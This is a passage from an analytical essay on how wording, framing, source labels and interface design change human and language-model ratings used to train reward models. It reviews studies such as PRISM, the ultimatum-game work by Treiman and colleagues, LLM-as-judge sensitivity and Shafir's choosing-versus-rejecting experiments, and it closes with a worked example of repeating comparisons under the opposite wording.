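| Pushing a nuclear reactor past its safety limits | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

Only the reactor pair shows a clear shift in the average rating. More than a fifth of people rated the two app requests very differently, but the differences went in both directions and nearly cancelled out. A reward model trained on enough of these ratings would learn roughly the same harm score from either wording of the app request, but different scores from the two wordings of the reactor request.

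One person rated the first reactor request 100 and the second 0. The first mentions ignoring alarms, and the second mentions maximising power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. Both would be dangerous to answer, but a reader could think an engineer wrote the second, so the wording may have changed people's beliefs about who was asking.

In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases where a person gave identical replies scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. One person scored the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. A reader could see that answer as either balanced or evasive.

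These cases do not show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. The researchers also considered content when classifying the cases. They thought nobody could plausibly have a preference about a greeting, so it is not surprising that they classified all 18 cases with generic content as non-attitudes. The person who scored the greeting may have liked it equally each time and been unsure what the numbers meant. A score of 100 could mean that nothing was wrong with it, and 50 that it was nothing special. The person may also have been careless. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, but someone can pass a check and still rate a greeting carelessly.

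They also surveyed 15 people about two pairs of reworded requests and found a significant shift for one pair. They report that about 13% of participants, or two people, changed a rating by 15 points or more. That is hard to reconcile with their other figures, which imply that the average for one pair moved by at least 25 points. I give this survey very little weight.

### What filtering inconsistent raters changes

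To see whether inconsistency affects the final labels, Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the PluriHarms requests into themes such as self-harm and privacy. They measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, compared with random selections of that person's ratings. People with below-median variation rated requests 13 points more harmful on average. They then simulated panels of five raters, which labelled a request harmful if most members rated it above 50. They report that filtering out the more variable raters flipped the majority label for 18.6% of requests.

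In the appendix, 17 labels flip when only the less variable raters are kept, and 11 flip when only the more variable raters are kept. The headline figure of 18.6% would match the 17 flips if there were about 91 requests, or all 28 flips if there were about 150. It may combine both filters, in which case removing just the more variable raters flipped about 11% of the labels.

The larger problem is that varied ratings within a theme are not necessarily inconsistent. Two requests about self-harm can differ greatly in how dangerous they are. Strict raters may also vary less because their scores are already near the top of the scale. Suppose a lenient rater gives a mild request 50 and a severe one 90, while a strict rater gives them 90 and 100. Both make the same distinction, but the strict rater's scores are closer together. Comparing each person's ratings within a theme with her ratings elsewhere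 doesn't fully correct for this, because the other ratings include harmless requests, which score near the bottom of the scale.

Filtering might therefore keep the strict raters rather than the reliable ones, and the new labels would reflect a stricter standard of harm. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model on the filtered ratings, and they say it is still an open question whether filtering would improve one.

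### Whether a better model of error would be enough

One objection is that researchers already have the tools to handle inconsistent answers, because a Bradley–Terry model can include terms for each rater's habits and each item's peculiarities, much like the frame term above. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such extensions could help, but argue that different kinds of inconsistency need different treatment. A company should discard an answer that reflects no real view, but an answer that depends on the frame still contains some information. They also argue that the errors lean towards leniency, which standard noise models handle badly.

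The critic is right when the frame varies and the company has recorded it, because the model can then estimate *f*. If every rater saw the same wording, no model of error can distinguish a large true difference from a small one plus the effect of the frame. The evidence for a lean towards leniency is weaker than it looks, because the end of the scale could produce the same pattern. The argument about different kinds of answer is stronger. Someone with no view and someone torn between good reasons may both pick A half the time, so the model predicts their choices equally well, but only the second person could explain what would make either reply better.

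A word in the question can also mean different things to different raters. Some may take "helpful" to mean informative, and others emotionally supportive. Suppose half the raters read it each way, and reply A is more informative while reply B is more supportive by the same amount. If the first group picks A 73% of the time, the second picks it 27% of the time. In the pooled data each reply wins half the time, so the two look equally good, although neither group thinks so. Asking everyone again would not reveal the problem, because each person applies her own meaning consistently. A model with a term for each rater could detect the split, but not whether the raters disagreed about what they valued or about what the word meant.

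### Knowing that the answers will train an AI

Knowing what the answers are for can change them, even if everyone understands the question in the same way. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) had 213 people respond to offers in an ultimatum game. Each person saw 24 proposals for splitting $10, half labelled as coming from another participant and half from an AI. About half of the people learned that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session, and this group refused offers of $3 or less more often than the others did.

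They might have been trying to get a better deal for themselves later. In a second experiment, with 335 people, some learned that only other participants would face the AI they trained. This group refused low offers about as often as people who expected to face the AI themselves, and both groups refused them more often than people who were not training an AI. The test statistics imply a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.6 to 0.7 in the second. Both gaps are larger than the 0.2 to 0.3 I would expect from giving a game two contrasting names.

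The sacrifice was small, since refusing $3 cost 15 cents at most, and only if the experimenters drew that round for payment. The people training an AI also saw a picture of a webcam in every round, which may have made them feel watched. Nobody else saw it, so the experimenters cannot separate its effect from that of the training.

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, report the same pattern across five experiments. They also invited people back to play again and told them that their choices would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one before still refused more unfair offers, which the researchers interpret as a habit. This resembles the noise experiments, in which people's first answer influenced their later ones even after the reason for it had gone.

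In *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an article from the researchers' university, WashU, Kool cautions that being told about the training may have brought out participants' natural tendency to refuse unfair offers, rather than made them think about the future.

Three later experiments tested this more directly. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) told some people that they would train an AI to respond to proposals that they or others would make in a later session. Someone who expected to make proposals to this AI could gain twice by accepting low offers, because she would get the money now and teach the AI to accept her own low offers later. But people refused unfair offers. The researchers conclude that people relied more on intuition than on calculation, though someone who had thought carefully and cared about fairness might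 also have refused.

Training an AI may not distort people's answers. An ordinary responder decides only whether to take $2, while someone training an AI also influences how it will treat people. Both answers could be sincere, because the choices have different consequences. The trainers' choices would mislead a developer who wanted to predict which offers people accept in ordinary life, but might be more useful to one who wanted to know how people think an AI should behave.

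### Labels on the text being rated

A label naming a reply's author could also work like a frame. If a rater knows that an AI wrote both replies, a general dislike of AI-written text should lower both scores equally and leave her choice unchanged. The dislike matters when she compares an AI's reply with a person's, or scores a single reply. Suppose the AI's reply is better by 0.5 but its label lowers its score by 0.6. People would then pick the human's reply slightly more than half the time. A reward model trained on these choices, with only the text as input, might learn to penalise phrases typical of AI writing, even when a person wrote them.

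The games give some idea of how people respond to an AI, but they don't show how large such a penalty would be. Dvorak and colleagues found that people cooperated less when ChatGPT decided for their partner. But in both 2023 experiments by Treiman and colleagues, people accepted offers labelled as coming from an AI about as often as those labelled as coming from a human. A player who distrusts an AI's next move has no similar reason to dislike a paragraph she can read and judge for herself. She might still distrust its factual claims if she couldn't check them, and then the label would be evidence about the reply.

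### Whether model judges avoid the problem

Researchers now often use a language model as a judge in place of human raters. A model judge is cheaper and usually gives the same answer when asked again. But as with people, repeating a question in the same words does not show how the wording affects the answer.

Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, had seven language models label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech. They kept the definitions the same and varied only the design of the task. The models labelled tweets one at a time or in batches of six, answered the two questions together or separately, and did so with or without stating their confidence. A model's typical agreement with itself was 0.91 when the researchers repeated a task and 0.76 when they changed the design, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected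 by chance. The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%, depending on the model and the design.

Labelling more tweets would not solve this. With 3,000 tweets, the ordinary margin of error for the share of offensive tweets is about 1.5 percentage points. Including the variation between models and designs raises it to about 13 points.

People's labels for the same tweets also depended on the design, but less than the models' labels did. For offensive language, the standard deviation between designs was 3.3 points for people and 4.6 for models. For hate speech, it was 2.7 for people and 5.1 for models. The comparison is rough because the designs were not identical for people and models. Asking both questions together even had opposite effects, lowering the share of tweets that people called offensive by 6 points and raising the models' share by almost 3. Trying out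 a task on people is therefore a poor way to predict how its design will affect a model.

Reiter and colleagues did not train any models on these labels. But they cite work by Kern and colleagues (2023), the source of the human labels, which found that the design of a labelling task also affects how well models trained on the labels perform. This is some evidence for the step that Ghafouri and colleagues did not test, though it concerns labels for tweets rather than RLHF.

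*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten recent models as judges of tone, toxicity and factual accuracy. Their average ratings differed from people's by only 0.11 points on a seven-point scale, but changing the rating scale could shift a judge's average by as much as 0.93 points. Judges rated text as more toxic on a scale from −3 to 3, perhaps because they treated zero as neutral rather than as the middle of the scale.

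When the judges marked answers as correct or incorrect, they were right 96.5% of the time, and the design rarely affected their accuracy. Detailed instructions produced a 29-percentage-point drop in the share of errors that were too lenient, but this amounts to only about six answers, because a judge with average accuracy made about 21 errors on 600 questions. The accuracy figure may also be somewhat too high, since the researchers took most of the correct labels from the judges' own near-unanimous verdicts.

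Comparisons between replies are closer to what RLHF uses. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a test of two judges on ten questions, with two versions of the instructions that were meant to be equivalent. The reply that a judge usually preferred changed between versions in 5 of 20 cases. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 10% to 50%. One version also told the judge to work step by step, so the versions differed in more than wording.

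Models may have learned some of these reactions from people. In *Comparing the Framing Effect in Humans and LLMs on Naturally Occurring Texts*, Lior, Naccache and Stanovsky (2025) took 1,000 statements from Amazon reviews and added to each a clause with the opposite sentiment. Five people and eleven models then judged whether each statement was positive or negative overall. Every model's judgements correlated with people's, at 0.52 or more. People and models, except GPT-4o, changed their verdict more readily when a good point followed a bad one than when a bad point followed a good one.

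People thought "I love it! But it's too expensive" was positive overall, while GPT-5-mini gave more weight to the complaint. This is not framing in the sense used here, because the added clause contains new information. In a separate check, the models kept the same positive or negative verdict for a little over 70% of statements after a paraphrase.

*FRAGILE* offers a cleaner test because its scenarios, which cover moral problems, medical triage and legal judgments, keep the facts the same while varying features such as how vividly the story is told. These changes often destabilised the models' decisions. In *DeFrame*, Lim, Kim and Whang found that a model can look fair in a standard test and still give biased answers when the wording changes from "A is better than B" to "B is worse than A".

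The source of a claim can also sway model judges. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes judges that check the work of AI agents and are shown a claim about whether the work succeeded. The claim changed their verdicts most when it came from an expert in the field and least when it came from another model. These claims led judges to abandon correct verdicts. An expert's opinion is reasonable evidence, but the judges could inspect the work themselves. On four of the five datasets, a false report of failure did more damage than a false report of success. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) cites research by Germani and Spitale showing that attributing a text to a different source systematically biases models' output.

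A company that used one judge with one set of instructions would apply the same frame to every comparison. It could check the judge against human ratings, but those also depend on how the rating task is designed. A judge that perfectly matched people who answered Reiter's two questions separately would be 6 points too high on offensive language for people who answered them together.

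## Designing questions and feedback interfaces

The question a company asks its raters can affect which standard they use to judge an AI's replies. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* by steering raters towards the standard that a learning algorithm assumed they were using.

### Two ways to judge a drive

Participants compared short drives by a delivery van on a grid. The van lost 1 point for fuel on most moves and 50 for hitting a sheep. It earned 1 point for passing over a coin and 50 for reaching its destination. Most drives lasted three moves, so they often ended before the van reached its destination.

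Algorithms that learn from such comparisons usually assume that people prefer the drive that collects more points. People may instead judge how good the van's decisions were, measured by the points it gave up compared with the best available route.

Suppose the van starts four moves from the destination. One drive heads straight there and spends 3 points on fuel. The other goes the wrong way but breaks even by collecting a coin on every move. The second drive has the higher score so far, but the van can still finish with 47 points after the first drive and at most 46 after the second, because it would have to drive back. The first drive therefore reflects better decisions.

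The researchers taught everyone the points before asking for comparisons, so they knew which drive each standard favoured. They then tried three ways of steering people and compared each steered group with a control group. The table shows how often answers matched each standard in the control group and then in the group steered towards that standard.

| Method | People per group | Points collected | Quality of decisions |
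|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the relevant figures | about 40 | 49% → 75% | 56% → 76% |
| Training | 10 | 54% → 76% | 69% → 75% |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | 60% → 86% | 73% → 73% |
| Changing only the question | 9 | 55% → 65% | 70% → 69% |

Showing people the figures had a large effect, even though nobody told them to use the figures. This part of the experiment shows that raters are easy to influence, but it isn't a practical method, because a developer who could display the correct points for every reply would have little need to ask anyone.

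Training took longer. People learned to calculate one of the two quantities, practised on examples and received feedback. The researchers also changed the question for these groups, in one case to "which path has the highest score so far?", so the results combine the effects of training and wording. In a new game with a spaceship, training in points collected still had an effect, but training in the quality of decisions did not. People trained to judge the quality of decisions found it harder to concentrate, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue. This group also had less room to improve, since untrained people already followed that standard 73% of the time.

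The easiest method was to replace "Which path do you prefer?" with another question. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" raised agreement with the points standard by 10 percentage points, but asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" made no difference.

Nine people per group is very few, even though each made about 50 comparisons. If people's underlying rates of agreement vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the margin of error on the 10-point gain is about 11 points. The researchers also excluded 33 of the 60 recruits for this experiment for failing checks of understanding or attention. Less careful raters might respond more to the wording, or might hardly read it.

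In another version, tunnels moved the van to a random place on the map. The researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people think about where the van was likely to end up. The question had no clear effect on how closely answers matched that standard, but it significantly shifted them towards the quality of decisions. For the main experiment, the researchers had written candidate questions themselves and voted on which to use. A small trial with raters would be safer, especially as people tend to underestimate the effects of wording.

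### Better measurement or a different standard

An algorithm can learn less well from people's answers even when those answers fit its assumptions more closely. After people were trained to judge by points collected, three-quarters of their answers followed that standard. But an algorithm that assumed this standard learned to drive well less often from their answers than from those of untrained people.

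The choice of drives seems to be part of the reason. When both drives last three moves, adding 2 points to every move raises each total by 6 and leaves the comparison unchanged. Comparing such drives therefore can't show whether a move loses or earns a point, even with a better question. If the algorithm wrongly learns that moves earn points, its best plan is to drive forever. The researchers added 50 artificial comparisons in which one drive reached the destination early, and the results improved.

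Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say their methods change how people express their goals, not the goals themselves. That is reasonable in a game where the experimenters supply the goal. But people trained to judge by points collected rated their agreement with that rule at an average of 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 7, while people trained to judge by the quality of decisions rated their agreement with that rule at 6.3. Untrained people's choices also fit the decision rule better than the points rule. Training people to use the points rule therefore replaced a standard they found more convincing, at least during the task.

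Asking raters about a single quality does no harm if the company doesn't treat their answers as overall preferences. A shopper who says which of two coats is cheaper has not said which one she prefers. Similarly, a company can usefully ask which reply contains fewer factual errors, but it then has to decide how much accuracy should count against tact or brevity. Raters would have made that judgement themselves if the company had asked which reply they preferred overall.

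Asking both kinds of question can also provide more information than asking either alone. In a lottery example from Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, winning is a better outcome than losing, but buying the ticket may still be a bad decision. A system trained only on outcomes might learn to buy tickets.

### Choosing the better or rejecting the worse

The earlier example of a specific reply and a vague one depends on the assumption that people look for merits when they choose and faults when they reject. The psychologist Eldar Shafir proposed this in 1993 and reported that an option with strong merits and serious faults can do well in the first task and badly in the second.

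In one of his problems, participants imagined themselves on a jury in a custody case. Parent A was average in every respect. Parent B had a good income and a very close relationship with the child, but also travelled a lot for work and had minor health problems. When asked who should get custody, 64% picked Parent B. When asked who should be denied custody, 55% picked Parent B. These figures add up to 119%, but they would add up to 100% if the question made no difference.

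Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Accentuation and compatibility*, gave all eight of Shafir's problems to 1,026 people online. The table shows the same total for the more mixed option in each of the seven two-option problems.

| Problem | Original total | Replication total |
|---|---|---|
| Custody | 119% | 102% |
| Holiday | 115% | 96% |
| University course | 110% | 95% |
| First pair of lotteries | 125% | 113% |
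| Second pair of lotteries | 117% | 119% |
| Ice cream | 117% | 103% |
| Election candidates | 113% | 80% |

The margin of error on the new totals is about 6 points. Only the two lottery problems clearly repeated the original result. The election problem and the eighth problem, which had three lotteries, reversed it.

Misreading could produce much of this pattern. If a quarter of the people asked to reject an option accidentally marked the one they wanted, the share rejecting each option would move towards 50%. For six of the seven problems, this assumption predicts the share rejecting the mixed option to within 3 percentage points. Chandrashekar and colleagues found support for another explanation, that people give more weight to the differences between options when they choose because a choice needs more justification. This would also make rejections look less decisive, so the totals alone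 can't distinguish it from misreading.

Neither kind of slip explains how a majority could both award custody to a parent and deny it to the same parent. Shafir and Cheek (2024), in *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*, found that result again with an updated custody problem. They first asked people to rate the parents' qualities and found that some qualities had become more or less appealing since the original study. Average working hours, for example, had once seemed neutral but now counted in a parent's favour. With new descriptions, 71% of people awarded custody to the mixed parent and 57% denied it, a total of 128%. In a second version, the total was 119%.

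Shafir and Cheek chose the descriptions to make one parent strikingly mixed and the other bland. Their results are good evidence that the effect exists for such pairs, but they don't show how often it occurs in ordinary choices. FORRT's replication record, *Choosing versus rejecting*, reports that a much larger international project, Many Labs 2, found a small effect in the opposite direction with the original custody problem. So a company can't apply an effect size from the custody problem to AI replies. It would have to test its own pairs, including some where one reply combines good advice with an obvious fault and the other is merely safe.

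Asking for the "best" or the "worst" thing also changes how sharply reward models' scores distinguish between answers. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) had ten models score every word or word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the best thing ever?" and to the same question about the worst thing. When the question asked for the best thing, nine models' scores differed more between mildly and strongly positive words than between mildly and strongly negative ones. When it asked for the worst, five models showed the opposite pattern.

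Christian and colleagues suggest that asking human raters only which reply is better may leave reward models less sensitive to differences among harmful replies. This is plausible, but their experiment doesn't test it, because they changed the question the AI was supposed to answer and not the question put to raters. Testing the suggestion would require training one reward model on answers to "Which is better?" and another on answers to "Which is worse?", using the same replies.

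### General values and reactions to particular replies

A company can also ask people what they value in general. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared what people said they valued with how they scored replies in PRISM, the dataset that Ghafouri and colleagues checked for inconsistent scores. Its 1,396 participants rated the importance of qualities such as factuality, safety and creativity, and then scored 29,347 replies from 21 models.

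Reply length had the strongest association with the scores, although the survey had not asked about it. Among replies to the same prompt, one that was a standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher out of 100, after controlling for the model that wrote it and other features of the text. People who rated a quality as more important did not, on average, give noticeably more weight to the text feature meant to measure it when scoring replies.

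These results don't show that people don't know what they want, because some of the measures were crude. The one for factuality, for example, counted numbers and capitalised words, so a reply full of false dates would score well. When Chen and colleagues instead used other participants' impressions of each model, they found that people who cared more about a quality gave slightly higher scores to replies from models that others considered strong on it. The difference was less than 1 point out of 100 for a typical difference in priorities, but it was specific to that quality.

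Concrete requests were more informative about length than general priorities, which did not clearly indicate how much weight participants gave it when they scored replies. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight, and this held even when the researchers counted only earlier requests. However, the researchers' software caught only about a fifth of such requests, and some of those it flagged were not requests.

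Knowing people's requests barely helped predict which reply they would prefer. A model that ignored individual differences ranked 65.8% of pairs of replies correctly. Adding each person's requests improved accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, or about one more correct prediction in every 770. A better model of what people like in general improved accuracy by 1.11 points.

Chen and colleagues found evidence that people consistently differ in how much they reward length, but most people had only about six conversations, and estimates from one half of a person's conversations barely predicted the other half. Simulations that included real differences of the estimated size gave the same result, so the failure to predict individual choices does not show that people had no stable standards.

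Open questions reveal what people mean by a word, which ratings and sliders can hide. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed 1,500 PRISM participants' descriptions of how an AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and most other values appeared in fewer than a quarter of the descriptions. But some people who wanted truthfulness meant claims with sources, others meant expert opinion, and a few wanted unpopular views included.

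*PRISM-X* (2026) also separates honesty from factual accuracy when it groups people's preferences. An AI that sincerely repeats a false claim is honest but inaccurate. A slider labelled "truthful" would combine requests for honesty with requests for accuracy.

The form of the question also changes how important a value appears. PRISM participants rated factuality 89 out of 100 on average on a slider, but only about half mentioned truthfulness in their own words. The others may have taken it for granted. People can easily agree that something matters when they see it on a slider, but they mostly answer an open question with what comes to mind first.

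In their open answers, many people distinguished between what an AI should do by default and what it should do on request. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out that a choice between two replies cannot record this distinction. However, the question probably encouraged some of these answers, because it invited people to describe different behaviour in different contexts and gave professional help and storytelling as examples. The coding also involved a good deal of judgement, and agreement between the two human coders was only moderate, at 0.49 out of a possible 1.

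Open questions therefore seem most useful early on, when a company is deciding what to ask about. Ratings show how people respond to actual replies. If someone asks for short replies but keeps rating the longest one highest, the company can show her two of her ratings and ask about them. She might say that she wants short answers to simple questions, or that the short replies left out something she needed.

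### What the remedies fix and what they cost

Hiding who or what wrote each reply prevents source effects, which suits a developer comparing two models. It is less useful for learning how patients will respond to medical advice from an AI, because patients will know the source and may have good reason to be careful. Hiding the source also leaves raters to guess it. In the experiment where ChatGPT could secretly decide for a partner, people behaved as if they were dealing with a human. Asking raters afterwards who they thought wrote the reply would reveal such assumptions.

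Randomising the order of replies takes almost no effort, and it stops a bias towards the first reply from always helping the same model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues randomised the order of the drives and also gave the algorithm a second copy of each comparison with the drives swapped. Order may matter little in some tasks. In PRISM, the position of a quality in the survey changed its average importance by at most 1.4 points out of 100. Randomising labels works the same way when they are interchangeable, like "A" and "B", but it can't balance a word such as "helpful", which has no natural counterpart.

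Showing both descriptions together lets a rater say whether the difference between them should matter, as in the endorsement test. This takes longer, and it no longer puts the rater in the position of someone who sees only one description. A company could show both only when people have already given conflicting answers.

A "no preference" option reduces guessing, but the result then depends on how the company counts those answers. Suppose 60 of 100 people have no preference between two replies, 30 prefer the first and 10 prefer the second. If the company discards the 60, the first reply appears to win 75% of the time, although most people had no preference. If it counts each of the 60 as half a vote for each reply, the first wins 60%. Some people also choose the option to avoid thinking, and others may mean that the answer depends on something the question left out. Separate buttons for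 "equally good", "can't tell" and "it depends" would help to distinguish these reasons.

Fewer "can't tell" answers don't necessarily mean better questions. In the driving experiment, untrained people gave this answer in 27 of 500 comparisons, while people who had learned to judge by points collected gave it in only 3. Having a rule to apply made it easier for them to answer, but they were also the group that agreed less with their rule.

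Reporting the range of results across wordings shows how much a result depends on the wording. If 62% of people favour a reply under one wording and 50% under another, giving both numbers is more informative than giving the 56% average. The range covers only the wordings tested, and an algorithm may still need a single number. But the range can help developers avoid treating a preference as strong when it disappears under another reasonable wording.

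### Repeating 100 comparisons out of 1,000

To get such a range, a company can repeat some comparisons under the opposite frame. Imagine 1,000 raters who each compare a bold reply, which gives specific advice, with a cautious one. The company asks "Which is better?" and 620 raters choose the bold reply. A week later, it picks 100 of these comparisons at random and asks the same raters "Which is worse?", with the replies in the same positions. These are invented results for the 100:

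| | Later rejects the cautious reply | Later rejects the bold reply |
|---|---|---|
| **First chose the bold reply** | 45 | 17 |
| **First chose the cautious reply** | 5 | 33 |

The bold reply wins 62 comparisons under the first question and 50 under the second. This 12-point difference has a margin of error of about 9 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

Some of the 22 people who reversed their choice may have been careless or changed their minds during the week. The company can check this by repeating another 100 comparisons with the original wording. Suppose 10 people reverse their choice, 5 in each direction. Ordinary inconsistency could then account for nearly half of the 22 reversals, but it would not explain why 17 of them went in the same direction.

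The company can now say that the wording matters for this set of comparisons, and that support for bold replies is about 62% under one question and 50% under the other. Among the consistent choosers, 58% preferred the bold reply, but that figure comes from only 78 people and has a margin of error of 11 points, so consistent choosers in general might be evenly divided. This result doesn't justify training a model to be bold on the grounds that raters clearly want it.

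The results do not show what the 22 people who reversed their choice prefer. The share of the 100 who prefer the bold reply could be from 45%, if none of the 22 do, to 67%, if all of them do. The company could show these 22 people both questions together and ask for their reasons, which would be much cheaper than doing so for all 1,000.

About 200 of the raters in the 900 comparisons that the company did not repeat would probably reverse their choice too, but the check doesn't identify them. Subtracting 12 points from the support for every bold reply would also be a mistake, because the effect might come mostly from pairs where the bold reply contains an obvious error. The company could instead record the wording used for each answer and include it as a term in its model, though it would have too few repeats to estimate a separate effect for each kind of reply.

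A hundred repeats are enough to catch a large wording effect, but not to rule out a modest one. If the gap had been 4 points, the company could not have concluded that wording was unimportant, because 100 repeats can easily miss an effect of that size. With this many reversals, the company would need nearly 700 repeats for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point shift.

### If no wording is neutral

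A sceptic could reply that all this only replaces one frame with another. "Which is worse?" is no more neutral than "Which is better?", and averaging the answers still depends on choosing those two questions and weighting them equally. Plain wording does not solve the problem either, because players supply their own labels when a game has none.

No design removes every frame, but some frames come in pairs that differ only in a detail nobody wants the answer to depend on. When people compare two replies, for example, either reply can appear first, and either can be labelled "A". A company can use each version half the time without having to decide which is correct. Asking which reply is better and asking which is worse are less interchangeable, because one question may influence people more strongly or be easier to misread. Survival and mortality rates pose a similar problem, so it may be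 best to give people both figures.

Other frames change what the question is about, so averaging answers across them makes little sense. If half of the raters judge a drive by its immediate outcomes and half by the quality of its decisions, the combined result doesn't answer either question. The same problem arises if some people are asked which reply they prefer for themselves and others are asked which reply they think an AI should give to everyone.

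A company has to choose which question to ask and justify that choice by how it will use the answers. It has good reason to ask a user what she prefers for herself if it is building an assistant that adapts to her, but more reason to ask what the AI should do for everyone if it is setting a limit that will apply to millions of people. It should publish the exact wording and explain why it rejected the obvious alternative. It can also try the alternative on a sample of raters, report how much the answers change, and ask the raters whether they agree with the standard it asked them to apply.
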